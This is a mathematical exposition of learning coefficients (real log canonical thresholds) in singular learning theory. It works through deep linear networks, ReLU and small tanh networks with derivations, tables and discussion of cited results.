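The paper reports this as an observed pattern, but a scaling argument proves it for every $L$ and $r$. Use the coordinates $x$ and $u = x+y$, and multiply $x$ by $t$ and $u$ by $t^2$. To leading order, every entry of $W$ is then multiplied by $t^2$, because $y^2 = (u-x)^2$ behaves like $x^2$. Each coefficient of the network's output is a sum of products of

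$$N = 1+r+\dots+r^{L-1} = \frac{r^L-1}{r-1}$$

entries of $W$. The divergence, which is comparable to the sum of the squared coefficients, is therefore multiplied by $t^{4N}$, while areas are multiplied by $t\cdot t^2 = t^3$. The area where $K<\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/(4N)}$.

This step requires the leading part of the divergence to vanish only at the origin, since otherwise the area could be larger. The leading part of $W$ has rows $(u, x^2)$ and $(x^2, x^2)$. If this matrix is invertible, neither it nor the power $r$ turns a nonzero vector into zero, so the network isn't the zero function. The matrix is singular only if $x = 0$ or $u = x^2$. If $x = 0$, it multiplies the first coordinate by $u$, and if $u = x^2$ with $x \neq 0$, it keeps positive inputs positive. So the network is zero only if $x = u = 0$, and the formula also covers the missing entries of the table.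 For $r = 3$ and $L = 5$, it gives $3/484$.

The coefficient falls with depth even though the model always has two parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues attribute this to the repeated weights, which make the divergence vanish to a higher order at the origin, and the factor $N$ confirms it. They also use the table to measure the error of estimates made with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds noise to minibatch gradient steps.

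For larger networks, even writing down the polynomial takes a long time. With $r = 3$ and $L = 4$, the expansion took 868 of the 1,173 seconds.

### Limits and software

The algorithm needs a polynomial with rational coefficients that stays within constant factors of $K$. If the network's output is a polynomial in its inputs, and its coefficients are polynomials in the parameters with rational coefficients, then the sum of the squares of the output's coefficients is such a polynomial. For other networks, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues leave open how to find one.

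The algorithm computes the coefficient at one point at a time. One proposed way to find the global coefficient starts by writing the polynomial as a product of powers of square-free factors. At a smooth point of the zero set where only a factor with exponent $k$ vanishes, the local coefficient is $1/k$. Finitely many other points remain, and the algorithm can treat each after translating it to the origin. In the counterexample to Lin's conjecture, $x^4\bigl((x-1)^2+y^2\bigr)^3$, the exponent of $x$ gives $1/4$ along the line $x=0$, and only the isolated zero $(1,0)$ needs separate treatment. If such a point has irrational coordinates, the translated polynomial may no longer have rational coefficients, and the algorithm doesn't yet handle this case.

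The restriction to two parameters is harder to remove, because Varchenko's substitutions do not easily extend to more variables. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the RLCT in higher dimensions that avoids resolution of singularities. The complex threshold can be computed, because it is minus the largest root of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial of $f$, which is itself computable. Minus the RLCT is also a root of this polynomial, but not always the largest, and they know of no way to tell which root it is. For a larger model, their algorithm can find the exact coefficient when all but two of the weights are frozen, if the restricted divergence has a suitable polynomial form.

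Some software covers special cases with more parameters. Lin's library for the algebra system Singular draws the Newton polyhedron of an ideal, computes its distance for a given monomial prior or Jacobian factor, and checks nondegeneracy. If the check fails, the user has to find better coordinates.

*Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) provides a SageMath program that computes the threshold and its multiplicity for products of linear functions in any number of variables. For each intersection of the hyperplanes where the factors vanish, the calculation divides the codimension by the sum of the exponents of the factors that vanish there. A blow-up along the intersection would give the same ratio, and the threshold is the smallest of these ratios. For $x^2y^2(x+y)^2$, each of the three lines gives $1/2$ and the origin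 gives $2/6$, so $\lambda = 1/3$. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also have public SageMath code for two variables.

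## Linear networks and Aoyagi's exact values

In the regression model $y = abx$, the parameters $a$ and $b$ are the weights of a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Replacing them with matrices gives a linear network of any width, and multiplying more matrices gives a deep linear network. These networks express only linear functions, but they are singular because their parameters enter through a product. Lau and colleagues consider deep linear networks the most realistic setting with known learning coefficients, so these networks are natural benchmarks for estimators. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found the coefficients for one hidden layer in 2005, and Aoyagi alone found them for any number of layers in 2024.

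### One hidden layer

The network multiplies an input $x$ with $M$ coordinates by an $H \times M$ matrix $A$, and then by an $N \times H$ matrix $B$:

$$y = BAx + \text{noise},$$

with independent standard normal noise on each of the $N$ outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because a narrow hidden layer limits the rank of $BA$ to $H$. The true function multiplies $x$ by a matrix $T$ of rank $r$, and $r$ is at most the smallest of $M$, $N$ and $H$.

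Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, derives the divergence as

$$K(A,B) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\|(BA-T)x\|^2 .$$

If no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others, $K$ is within constant factors of the sum of the squared entries of $BA-T$. These entries therefore generate the ideal of the model, and the input distribution has no further effect on $\lambda$.

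Aoyagi and Watanabe's result has four cases. For a prior that is positive at the true parameters, Liu and Suzuki (2024) tabulate them in *Learning under Singularity* as follows.

| Case | Condition | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, $M+N+H+r$ even | none of those below | $\frac{MN}{2}-\frac{(M+N-H-r)^2}{8}$ | 1 |
| 1, $M+N+H+r$ odd | none of those below | $\frac{MN}{2}-\frac{(M+N-H-r)^2}{8}+\frac18$ | 2 |
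| 2 | $M+r > N+H$ | $\frac{HN-Hr+Mr}{2}$ | 1 |
| 3 | $N+r > M+H$ | $\frac{HM-Hr+Nr}{2}$ | 1 |
| 4 | $H+r > M+N$ | $\frac{MN}{2}$ | 1 |

The conditions are easier to remember in terms of the excess widths $M-r$, $N-r$ and $H-r$, which are how much wider each layer is than the truth requires. The condition $M+r > N+H$ is the same as $M-r > (N-r)+(H-r)$. So Case 1 applies when the three excess widths satisfy the triangle inequality, and each of the other cases applies when one of them is larger than the other two combined.

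With all sizes equal to 1, the formula must reproduce the product model. For a true slope of zero, $M+N+H+r = 3$ is odd, so

$$\lambda = \tfrac12 - \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac12, \qquad m = 2 .$$

For any other slope, $r = 1$ and the sum is 4, so $\lambda = 1/2$ with $m = 1$. Both results agree with the areas computed for that model.

The first case in which neither weight matrix reduces to a scalar or vector has $M = N = H = 2$. The network has eight parameters, so half the parameter count is 4.

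| True rank $r$ | $M+N+H+r$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $2-\frac48 = \frac32$ | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | $2-\frac18+\frac18 = 2$ | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | $2-0 = 2$ | 1 |

*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* points out that using the learning coefficient to choose a model's rank is circular, because the coefficient depends on the true rank. One of its examples has 3 inputs and 5 outputs. With those sizes, a network with three hidden units has $\lambda = 9/2$, $11/2$, $13/2$ and $15/2$ for true ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

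### Splitting off the true rank

When the true matrix $T$ has rank $r$, the problem reduces to a smaller one whose true matrix is zero. Changing the bases of the input and output spaces alters $K$ only by bounded factors, so we can assume that $T$ has the $r \times r$ identity matrix $I$ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

Near a true parameter, the top left block of $BA$ is close to $I$, so the first $r$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent. We can use them as the first $r$ vectors of a new basis for the hidden layer. This basis depends on the parameters, but the resulting change of variables is smooth and invertible, so it preserves $\lambda$ and $m$. In the new basis,

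$$A = \begin{pmatrix} I & C\\ 0 & D\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} P & Q\\ R & S\end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA - T = \begin{pmatrix} P-I & PC+QD\\ R & RC+SD\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of $P-I$ and $R$ can serve as coordinates. So can the entries of $PC+QD$, which replace those of $C$ because $P$ is invertible. Subtracting $R$ times $C$ from the last block leaves $SD$. The ideal is therefore generated by

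$$r^2 + r(N-r) + r(M-r) = r(M+N-r)$$

coordinates and the entries of $SD$, which involve separate variables. $S$ has size $(N-r)\times(H-r)$ and $D$ has size $(H-r)\times(M-r)$, so $SD$ is the product in a network with the excess widths as its sizes. Write $\lambda_0$ for the coefficient when the truth is zero. The rule for sums then gives

$$\lambda = \frac{r(M+N-r)}{2} + \lambda_0(M-r,\,N-r,\,H-r),$$

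and $m$ is the multiplicity of the smaller problem.

The number $r(M+N-r)$ is the dimension of the set of $N \times M$ matrices of rank $r$. Each of these dimensions contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, as in a regular model, and only the network's unused capacity is singular. For the $2\times2$ network with $r = 1$, the first term is $3/2$, and the remaining problem is the scalar product model with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. This explains the second row of the table. With $r = 2$, the first term is $4/2 = 2$ and nothing remains.

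### Why two 2×2 matrices give 3/2

In the row with $r = 0$, $K$ is comparable to the sum of the squared entries of $BA$. Multiplying all eight parameters by $t$ multiplies this sum by $t^4$, so blowing up the origin takes out a factor $u^4$, with Jacobian factor $|u|^7$ and ratio $8/4 = 2$. The remaining factor still vanishes in every direction where $BA = 0$, so 2 is only one candidate for the minimum.

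A smaller candidate comes from the geometry of the set of true parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) list the set's three components in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*. On one component $A = 0$, and on another $B = 0$. Each of these conditions takes four equations, so both components have codimension 4. On the third, both matrices have rank at most 1 and $BA = 0$, and the codimension is only 3.

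Take a point on the third component, such as

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Near it, write $A$ with rows $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(a_3,a_4)$, and $B$ with rows $(b_1,b_2)$ and $(b_3,b_4)$. The entries $a_1$ and $b_4$ are close to 1, and the rest are close to 0. The product has the entries

$$\begin{aligned} p_{11} &= b_1a_1+b_2a_3, & p_{12} &= b_1a_2+b_2a_4,\\ p_{21} &= b_3a_1+b_4a_3, & p_{22} &= b_3a_2+b_4a_4 .\end{aligned}$$

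To first order, $p_{11}$ is $b_1$, $p_{21}$ is $b_3+a_3$, and $p_{22}$ is $a_4$. These are independent, so the three functions can serve as coordinates. The fourth, $p_{12}$, has no first-order term, and it adds nothing to the ideal because with $v = a_2/a_1$

$$p_{12} = v\,p_{11} + \frac{b_2}{b_4}\,(p_{22}-v\,p_{21}) .$$

So $K$ is locally comparable to a sum of three squares, and the local coefficient is $3/2$. The global coefficient is therefore at most $3/2$. Points of this kind lie arbitrarily close to the origin, so the local coefficient at the origin is also at most $3/2$.

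This is the simplest case of a formula that Kurumadani proves for non-singular points, near which the true parameters form a smooth surface. Let $c$ be the codimension of the surface and $\rho$ the rank of the Fisher information matrix. Suppose that in the other $c-\rho$ directions across the surface, the log-likelihood ratio first changes at order $\mu$. Under a condition of linear independence,

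$$\lambda = \frac{\rho}{2} + \frac{c-\rho}{2\mu} .$$

In our example $c = \rho = 3$, so $\lambda = 3/2$. The cubic normal model at a true mean of zero has $c = 1$, $\rho = 0$ and $\mu = 3$, so $\lambda = 1/6$. Kurumadani also checks a network with one input, two hidden units, two outputs and a truth of rank 1. All its true parameters are non-singular with $c = \rho = 2$, so $\lambda = 1$, which agrees with the 2005 formula.

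The formula doesn't apply at the origin, where the three components meet. A later bound, from Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), does apply there, but it has the same weakness as the single blow-up. The bound gives the correct values for reduced-rank regression in Cases 2 to 4 but not in Case 1. For $M = N = H = d$ and a zero truth, the bound is $d^2/2$, while the true value is $3d^2/8$ for even $d$ and $(3d^2+1)/8$ for odd $d$. The proof uses only the directions of the blow-up in which a certain matrix has full rank. The smaller values come from the directions where the rank drops, which Kurumadani leaves to future work.

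### A proof for one hidden layer

So far we have only an upper bound of $3/2$. A different blow-up gives the exact value, and repeating it proves all four cases. We can assume $r = 0$ by the rank splitting.

We blow up the subspace $A = 0$ instead of the origin. We write $A = uA'$, where one entry of $A'$ equals 1. By symmetry, we can assume this is the top left entry. $A$ has $HM$ entries, so the Jacobian factor is $|u|^{HM-1}$.

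The first column of $BA'$ is the first column of $B$ plus a combination of the others, so its $N$ entries can replace the first column of $B$ as coordinates. Call this column $b'$. Subtracting multiples of it from the other columns of $BA'$ leaves a product $B_2A_2$. Here $B_2$ consists of the remaining $H-1$ columns of $B$, and $A_2$ is an $(H-1)\times(M-1)$ matrix whose entries can again serve as coordinates. Hence $K$ is comparable to

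$$u^2\bigl(\|b'\|^2 + \|B_2A_2\|^2\bigr).$$

The factor $u^2$ has ratio $HM/2$, and $\|b'\|^2$ contributes $N/2$. What remains is the original problem with $H$ and $M$ each smaller by 1. By the rules for products and sums,

$$\lambda_0(M,N,H) = \min\Bigl\{\frac{HM}{2},\; \frac N2 + \lambda_0(M-1,N,H-1)\Bigr\},$$

with $\lambda_0 = 0$ when $H$ or $M$ reaches 0. Applying this repeatedly gives

$$\lambda_0 = \tfrac12 \min_{k}\,\bigl\{\,kN + (H-k)(M-k)\,\bigr\}, \qquad 0 \le k \le \min(H,M),$$

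and $m$ is the number of values of $k$ that attain the minimum.

Each candidate is a count of conditions. Reducing the rank of $A$ to $k$ takes $(H-k)(M-k)$ conditions, and making $B$ send the $k$ remaining directions to zero takes another $kN$. For $2 \times 2$ matrices, the candidates for $k = 0, 1, 2$ are 4, 3 and 4, the codimensions of the three components. Only $k = 1$ attains the minimum of 3, so $\lambda = 3/2$ and $m = 1$.

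The expression in the braces is quadratic in $k$ and is smallest at $k = (H+M-N)/2$. The four cases depend on where this value of $k$ lies.

- If it is a whole number in the allowed range, then $\lambda_0 = \frac{HM}{2}-\frac{(H+M-N)^2}{8}$, which expands to the same polynomial as the first row of the table.
- If it lies halfway between two allowed whole numbers, they tie. Each exceeds the lowest value of the quadratic by $1/4$, which adds $1/8$ to $\lambda_0$ and raises $m$ to 2.
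- If it is negative, then $N > M+H$, the best choice is $k = 0$, and $\lambda_0 = HM/2$. This is Case 3. The parameters with $A = 0$ dominate.
- If it is too large, the best choice is the largest allowed $k$. This gives $HN/2$ when $M > N+H$, where $B = 0$ dominates, and $MN/2$ when $H > M+N$, where the hidden layer is wide enough for $BA$ to behave like a free $N \times M$ matrix.

### Any number of layers

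A deep linear network with $L$ weight matrices has $L+1$ layer widths, from $H_0$ for the input to $H_L$ for the output. Let $r$ be the rank of the true matrix, and let $e_s = H_s - r$ be the excess width of layer $s$. Aoyagi's 2024 theorem, which she restates in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, shows that only the smaller excess widths matter. We can select them as follows.

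1. Start with the two smallest excess widths.
2. Let $S$ be the sum of the selected widths and $\ell$ one less than their number.
3. If the next smallest excess width is at most $S/\ell$, select it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Aoyagi states this selection as two inequalities, $S \ge \ell e_s$ for every selected width and $S < \ell e_s$ for every other one. With the final values of $S$ and $\ell$, let $a$ be the number from 1 to $\ell$ that differs from $S$ by a multiple of $\ell$. Then

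$$\lambda = \frac{r(H_0+H_L-r)}{2} + \frac{S^2+a(\ell-a)}{4\ell} - \frac14\sum_{\text{selected } s} e_s^2, \qquad m = a(\ell-a)+1 .$$

The first term is again the contribution of a rank-$r$ matrix. For a given $r$, it depends only on the input and output widths. For two weight matrices, the third excess width is included exactly when it is no larger than the sum of the other two. This triangle inequality separates Case 1 from the other cases.

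A chain of $L$ scalars with a true product of zero tests the formula. All $L+1$ widths equal 1, and every one of them qualifies, so $\ell = L$, $S = L+1$ and $a = 1$. Therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{(L+1)^2+(L-1)}{4L} - \frac{L+1}{4} = \frac{2L}{4L} = \frac12, \qquad m = L .$$

The divergence of this model is the monomial $a_1^2a_2^2\cdots a_L^2$, for which the monomial rule gives the same result.

For a matrix example, take three $2\times2$ matrices and a true product of zero. All four excess widths are 2 and all qualify, so $\ell = 3$, $S = 8$ and $a = 2$. The formula gives

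$$\lambda = \frac{64+2}{12}-\frac{16}{4} = \frac32, \qquad m = 3 .$$

We can confirm both numbers by hand. Call the product $CBA$, and blow up $A = 0$ and $C = 0$ by writing $A = uA'$ and $C = vC'$, each with a top left entry of 1. Row and column operations turn $A'$ into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and $t$, and $C'$ into one with entries 1 and $s$. The operations on the side of $B$ only change the coordinates in $B$, and those on the outside only recombine the generators of the ideal. Hence $K$ is comparable to

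$$u^2v^2\bigl(b_{11}^2 + t^2b_{12}^2 + s^2b_{21}^2 + s^2t^2b_{22}^2\bigr),$$

with Jacobian factor $|u|^3|v|^3$. The ratios for $u$ and $v$ are both 2. Inside the bracket, $b_{11}^2$ contributes $1/2$. The next two terms are products of squares in separate variables, so together they contribute 1, with multiplicity $2+2-1 = 3$. The last term excludes some of the minimisers in the volume argument for the Newton polyhedron, but a two-dimensional set of them remains, so it changes neither number. The bracket has coefficient $3/2$, which is below 2, and $m = 3$.

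### What depth changes

Adding the third matrix left $\lambda$ at $3/2$ and raised only the multiplicity. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi work out the general pattern for networks whose widths all equal $d$ when the true function is zero. Their formula gives $\lambda = d(d+1)/4$ whenever there are at least $d$ weight matrices. The table shows this for width 100.

| Weight matrices | $\lambda$ | Half the parameter count |
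|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,750 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 2,750 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 2,525 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,525 | 5,000,000 |

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* says that $\lambda$ decreases as the number of layers increases, and counts this among the theoretical reasons why deep linear networks are effective. The table only partly supports the first claim, since nearly all of the decrease comes from the first ten matrices and $\lambda$ stops decreasing at 100 matrices. If the truth has the highest rank that the network can express, $\lambda$ does not decrease at all, because at least one excess width is zero and $\lambda = r(H_0+H_L-r)/2$ at every depth.

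When the truth is zero, the order of the widths doesn't affect $\lambda$ or $m$, because the theorem uses only the widths' sizes. A network with widths 2, 3, 2 has 12 parameters, and one with widths 2, 2, 3 has 10, yet both have $\lambda = 2$ and $m = 2$. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call the corresponding fact about codimensions surprising, since reordering the widths can change both the number of components and their dimensions.

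### The solution set and its other points

The main result of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi is that, for a deep linear network, $\lambda$ is half the codimension of the set of true parameters (the smallest codimension, if the components differ). They compute this codimension from the theory of matrix chains and match it to Aoyagi's longer formula, so they reinterpret her theorem rather than prove it independently.

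In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on $\lambda$. For $K = a^2b^4$, half the codimension is $1/2$, but $\lambda$ is $1/4$. In a linear network, the smooth points of the largest component attain the minimum, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular". Their statement of the multiplicity leaves out the final $+1$ in Aoyagi's formula. For two $2\times2$ matrices it would give $m = 0$, but a pole has order at least 1.

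The theorem gives only the global coefficient. At any true parameter, the local coefficient is at most half the local codimension, which is the smallest codimension among the components through that point. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect equality at every true parameter but don't prove it.

The method used for the rank splitting proves this for one hidden layer. Suppose the truth is zero, and take a true parameter where $A$ has rank $k$ and $B$ has rank $l$. The same kind of row and column operations turn $Nk+Ml-kl$ generators into coordinates and leave a zero-truth problem at the origin, with input size $M-k$, output size $N-l$ and hidden width $H-k-l$. In both parts the coefficient is half the codimension, so the local coefficient is too. If the truth isn't zero, splitting off its rank first reduces the problem to this one.

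For two $2\times2$ matrices whose true product is zero, the local coefficient is 2 where one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, and $3/2$ at every other true parameter. If training ended at $A = 0$ with $B$ invertible, an accurate local estimate would be 2, even though Aoyagi's formula gives $3/2$.

### Biases and ReLU units

Adding a bias to every unit of a deep linear network increases $\lambda$ by half the number of outputs and leaves $m$ unchanged. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* proves this by combining all the biases into one constant shift of the output. The components of the shift can replace the biases of the last layer as coordinates, so each contributes $1/2$. (The paper swaps the names of the input and output layers in places, but the extra term counts outputs.)

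The same paper extends the formula to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is

$$y = B\,(Ax+c)_+ + \text{noise},$$

where $c$ contains the hidden biases and the subscript $+$ replaces negative entries with zero. The noise is Gaussian, the network can express the truth, and the prior is positive at the true parameter. The theorem first removes every hidden unit whose output is zero for all inputs throughout a neighbourhood of the true parameter. It then groups the remaining units by the region of inputs where they are active. Within its region, each group acts as a linear network with one extra input that always equals 1, because this input carries the bias. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the sum of the groups' coefficients from the linear formula, and $m-1$ is the sum of their values of $m-1$.

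In the paper's example, two positive inputs feed the hidden units $(x_1+x_2-2)_+$ and $(-x_1-x_2-1)_+$. The second is never active, so the theorem removes it along with its four parameters. The first gives a linear network with three inputs, one hidden unit, one output and rank 1, so

$$\lambda = \frac{1\cdot(3+1-1)}{2} = \frac32 .$$

Half the parameter count is 4. A direct count confirms the $3/2$. The active unit has four parameters, but multiplying its input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the function it computes. That leaves three effective parameters, and half of three is $3/2$.

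The theorem probably needs another assumption. Its proof treats the active regions as fixed, although their boundaries move with the parameters. This makes no difference to leading order for a single unit, but it can for two units that switch on at the same place. Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true function be $(x-\frac12)_+$, and consider the model

$$s_1(x-t_1)_+ + s_2(x-t_2)_+$$

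near a true parameter with $t_1 = t_2 = \frac12$ and with $s_1$ and $s_2$ both positive. To the right of both switching points, the error is a linear function of $x$. Its slope and intercept can serve as coordinates, and together they contribute 1 to $\lambda$. Between the switching points, the error is of order $|t_1-t_2|$ on an interval of that length. This adds a term of order $|t_1-t_2|^3$ to $K$ and $1/3$ to $\lambda$, so the local coefficient is $4/3$.

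The theorem gives 1 if the two units form one group and 2 if they form separate groups. Its values seem reliable when the units switch on at different places, or when each unit is active on the whole range of inputs, which makes the network linear on that range.

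## Small tanh networks and other nonlinear examples

A linear network is singular because its weights enter only through a product. A smooth nonlinear activation function keeps that product and adds conditions of higher degree. (ReLU has no power series at zero, so ReLU networks need the separate treatment already described.) The smallest examples have one input, one output and $H$ hidden tanh units:

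$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^H a_i\tanh(b_ix) .$$

The output has standard normal noise, and the true function is zero at first, so $K = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]$. Inputs have a positive density on an interval around zero, and the parameters range over a bounded region around the origin with a positive prior.

### One hidden unit

For $H = 1$,

$$K(a,b) = \tfrac12\,a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)] .$$

The quotient $\mathbb{E}[\tanh^2(bx)]/b^2$ is continuous and positive, and equals $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ at $b = 0$. It therefore stays between two positive constants, so $K$ is comparable to $a^2b^2$. This gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, as for the linear model $y = abx$. The cubic and higher terms of tanh don't change these values, because they vanish wherever the linear term does.

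### Two hidden units

With two units, the linear terms can cancel while the cubic ones do not. Write $p_j = a_1b_1^j+a_2b_2^j$. Since $\tanh z = z-\frac13z^3+\frac2{15}z^5-\dots$,

$$f(x) = p_1x-\tfrac13p_3x^3+\tfrac2{15}p_5x^5-\dots$$

The first two conditions imply all the others. For example,

$$p_5 = (b_1^2+b_2^2)\,p_3-b_1^2b_2^2\,p_1,$$

and the same recursion gives $p_7$, $p_9$ and so on. The ideal is therefore generated by $p_1$ and $p_3$. As functions of the input, $x$ and $x^3$ are linearly independent, so $K$ is comparable to $p_1^2+p_3^2$ when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are small.

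In these parameters, the Newton polyhedron gives $\lambda = 1$, which is too large because $a_1b_1$ and $a_2b_2$ can cancel. A blow-up of the subspace $b_1 = b_2 = 0$ separates the cancellation from the rest. By symmetry between the units, we can assume $|b_2| \le |b_1|$ and set $b_1 = s$, $b_2 = st$ with $|t| \le 1$. The Jacobian factor is $|s|$, and

$$p_1 = s(a_1+a_2t), \qquad p_3 = s^3(a_1+a_2t^3) .$$

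Now let $a' = a_1+a_2t$ replace $a_1$. Subtracting $s^2p_1$ from $p_3$ leaves $-s^3c$, where $c = a_2t(1-t^2)$. Hence $K$ is comparable to

$$s^2a'^2+s^6c^2 .$$

The factor $c$ vanishes when the second unit's output weight is zero, its input weight is zero, or its input weight equals the first unit's up to sign. In each case, the first unit could produce the same network output alone.

Two more blow-ups finish the calculation, each along the subspace where $s$ and the current form of $a'$ vanish. The table gives the three resulting charts. The Jacobian factor includes the $|s|$ from the first blow-up.

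| Substitution | $K$ is comparable to | Jacobian factor | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = uv,\; a' = u$ | $u^4v^2(1+u^2v^4c^2)$ | $u^2\lvert v\rvert$ | $u$: $3/4$, $v$: $1$ |
| $s = uv,\; a' = u^2v$ | $u^6v^4(1+v^2c^2)$ | $\lvert u\rvert^3v^2$ | $u$: $2/3$, $v$: $3/4$ |
| $s = s,\; a' = s^2v$ | $s^6(v^2+c^2)$ | $\lvert s\rvert^3$ | $s$: $2/3$ |

In the last row, the bracket can vanish. Its own coefficient is then $1/2$ from $v^2$ and $1/2$ from $c^2$, for a total of 1, and the product rule keeps the smaller value, $2/3$. No second coordinate attains $2/3$ at the same point, so

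$$\lambda = \tfrac23, \qquad m = 1 .$$

Away from $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, a shorter calculation gives the same number. Suppose $b_1 = b_2 = 0$ and $a_1 \neq 0$. Then $p_1$ can replace $b_1$ as a coordinate, and setting it to zero turns $p_3$ into

$$a_2b_2^3\Bigl(1-\frac{a_2^2}{a_1^2}\Bigr).$$

The coordinate $p_1$ contributes $1/2$ and the factor $b_2^3$ contributes $1/6$, so the local coefficient is $2/3$ at every true parameter with $b_1 = b_2 = 0$. At all other true parameters it is 1. For example, if the input weights are nonzero and differ in absolute value, the two tanh functions are linearly independent, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ contribute $1/2$ each.

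The posterior therefore favours small input weights over small output weights. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the input weights can be as large as $\varepsilon^{1/6} = 0.1$, provided $a_1b_1+a_2b_2$ stays within about $0.001$ of zero.

### Vandermonde matrices and the exact formula

For $H$ units, the sums $p_j = \sum_i a_ib_i^j$ with $j = 1, 3, \dots, 2H-1$ generate the ideal. In matrix form,

$$(p_1,\,p_3,\,\dots,\,p_{2H-1}) = (a_1,\dots,a_H)\begin{pmatrix} b_1 & b_1^3 & \cdots & b_1^{2H-1}\\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots\\ b_H & b_H^3 & \cdots & b_H^{2H-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

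Each row of a Vandermonde matrix lists the successive powers of one number. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, names these singularities after the matrix and lets the exponents follow any arithmetic progression. The exponents are 1, 3, 5 and so on for tanh, and 1, 2, 3 and so on for normal mixtures with a known variance.

Up to sign, the determinant of the matrix above is

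$$b_1\cdots b_H\prod_{i<j}(b_i^2-b_j^2) .$$

Where it is nonzero, the $p_j$ are all zero only if every $a_i$ is zero, and the local coefficient is $H/2$. The coefficient can be smaller only where an input weight is zero or two input weights are equal up to sign.

Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact coefficient for any $H$ when the true function is zero. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives it as

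$$\lambda = \frac{H+k^2+k}{4k+2}, \qquad k = \lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor ,$$

where $k$ is the largest whole number not above $\sqrt H$. For $H = 1$ and $H = 2$ we have $k = 1$, and the formula gives $3/6 = 1/2$ and $4/6 = 2/3$, in agreement with the hand calculations. The multiplicity comes from a rule in Aoyagi (2010), *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*. For a zero truth, $m = 2$ when $H$ is a perfect square, and $m = 1$ otherwise.

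| $H$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3/2 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

### Why the coefficient grows more slowly than the width

A volume estimate explains the formula. Suppose every input weight is at most about $\varepsilon^t$ in size. Such parameters fill a volume of about $\varepsilon^{Ht}$. On this set $p_j$ is already as small as $\varepsilon^{jt}$, so the condition $|p_j| < \sqrt\varepsilon$ reduces the volume only by a further factor of $\varepsilon^{1/2-jt}$, and not at all once $jt \ge 1/2$. If the first $k$ odd powers still impose a condition, the total exponent is

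$$Ht+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(\frac12-(2j-1)t\Bigr) = \frac k2+(H-k^2)\,t,$$

because the first $k$ odd numbers add up to $k^2$. The minimum is at $t = 1/(4k+2)$ with $k = \lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor$, and its value is the exact formula. The estimate counts only some of the parameters with $K < \varepsilon$, so by itself it proves an upper bound. The exact theorem shows that no other parameters do better.

Kurumadani's upper bound for three-layer networks, which was not always exact for linear networks, extends this calculation to other networks and comes with a shopping analogy. The budget is the number of input weights, here $H$. Each condition is an item whose price is its degree in the input weights, here 1, 3, 5 and so on. A shopper buys the cheapest items first, can buy a fraction of the last one, and can buy at most as many items as there are output weights. The number of items bought is $2\lambda$.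 With two tanh units, a budget of 2 buys the first item and a third of the second, so $2\lambda = 4/3$.

Watanabe states a simpler bound, $\lambda \le \sqrt H/2$, which follows from the volume estimate if $k$ can be any positive real number. The exact value equals this bound when $H$ is a perfect square and is linear in $H$ between consecutive squares.

If the input weights are fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained, the model is regular and $\lambda = H/2$. Also training the input weights doubles the number of parameters but lowers $\lambda$. Watanabe relates this to a general inequality: the free energy with fixed input weights, averaged over draws from their prior, is never less than the average free energy of the full model. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the full model averages the probability of the data over the input weights before taking the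 negative logarithm, while the fixed-weight average takes the negative logarithm first.

### The distribution of inputs

Two hidden units impose two conditions only if the inputs can distinguish $x$ from $x^3$. Suppose instead that every input equals one nonzero number $x_0$. The variables $\beta_i = \tanh(b_ix_0)$ can replace the $b_i$ as coordinates, and

$$K = \tfrac12\,(a_1\beta_1+a_2\beta_2)^2 .$$

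Away from the origin, $a_1\beta_1+a_2\beta_2$ has a nonzero gradient, so the local coefficient is $1/2$. Blowing up the origin factors out $u^4$ and gives a Jacobian factor $|u|^3$, so the ratio is $(3+1)/4 = 1$. The remaining factor again has coefficient $1/2$. Hence $\lambda$ falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$, with $m = 1$.

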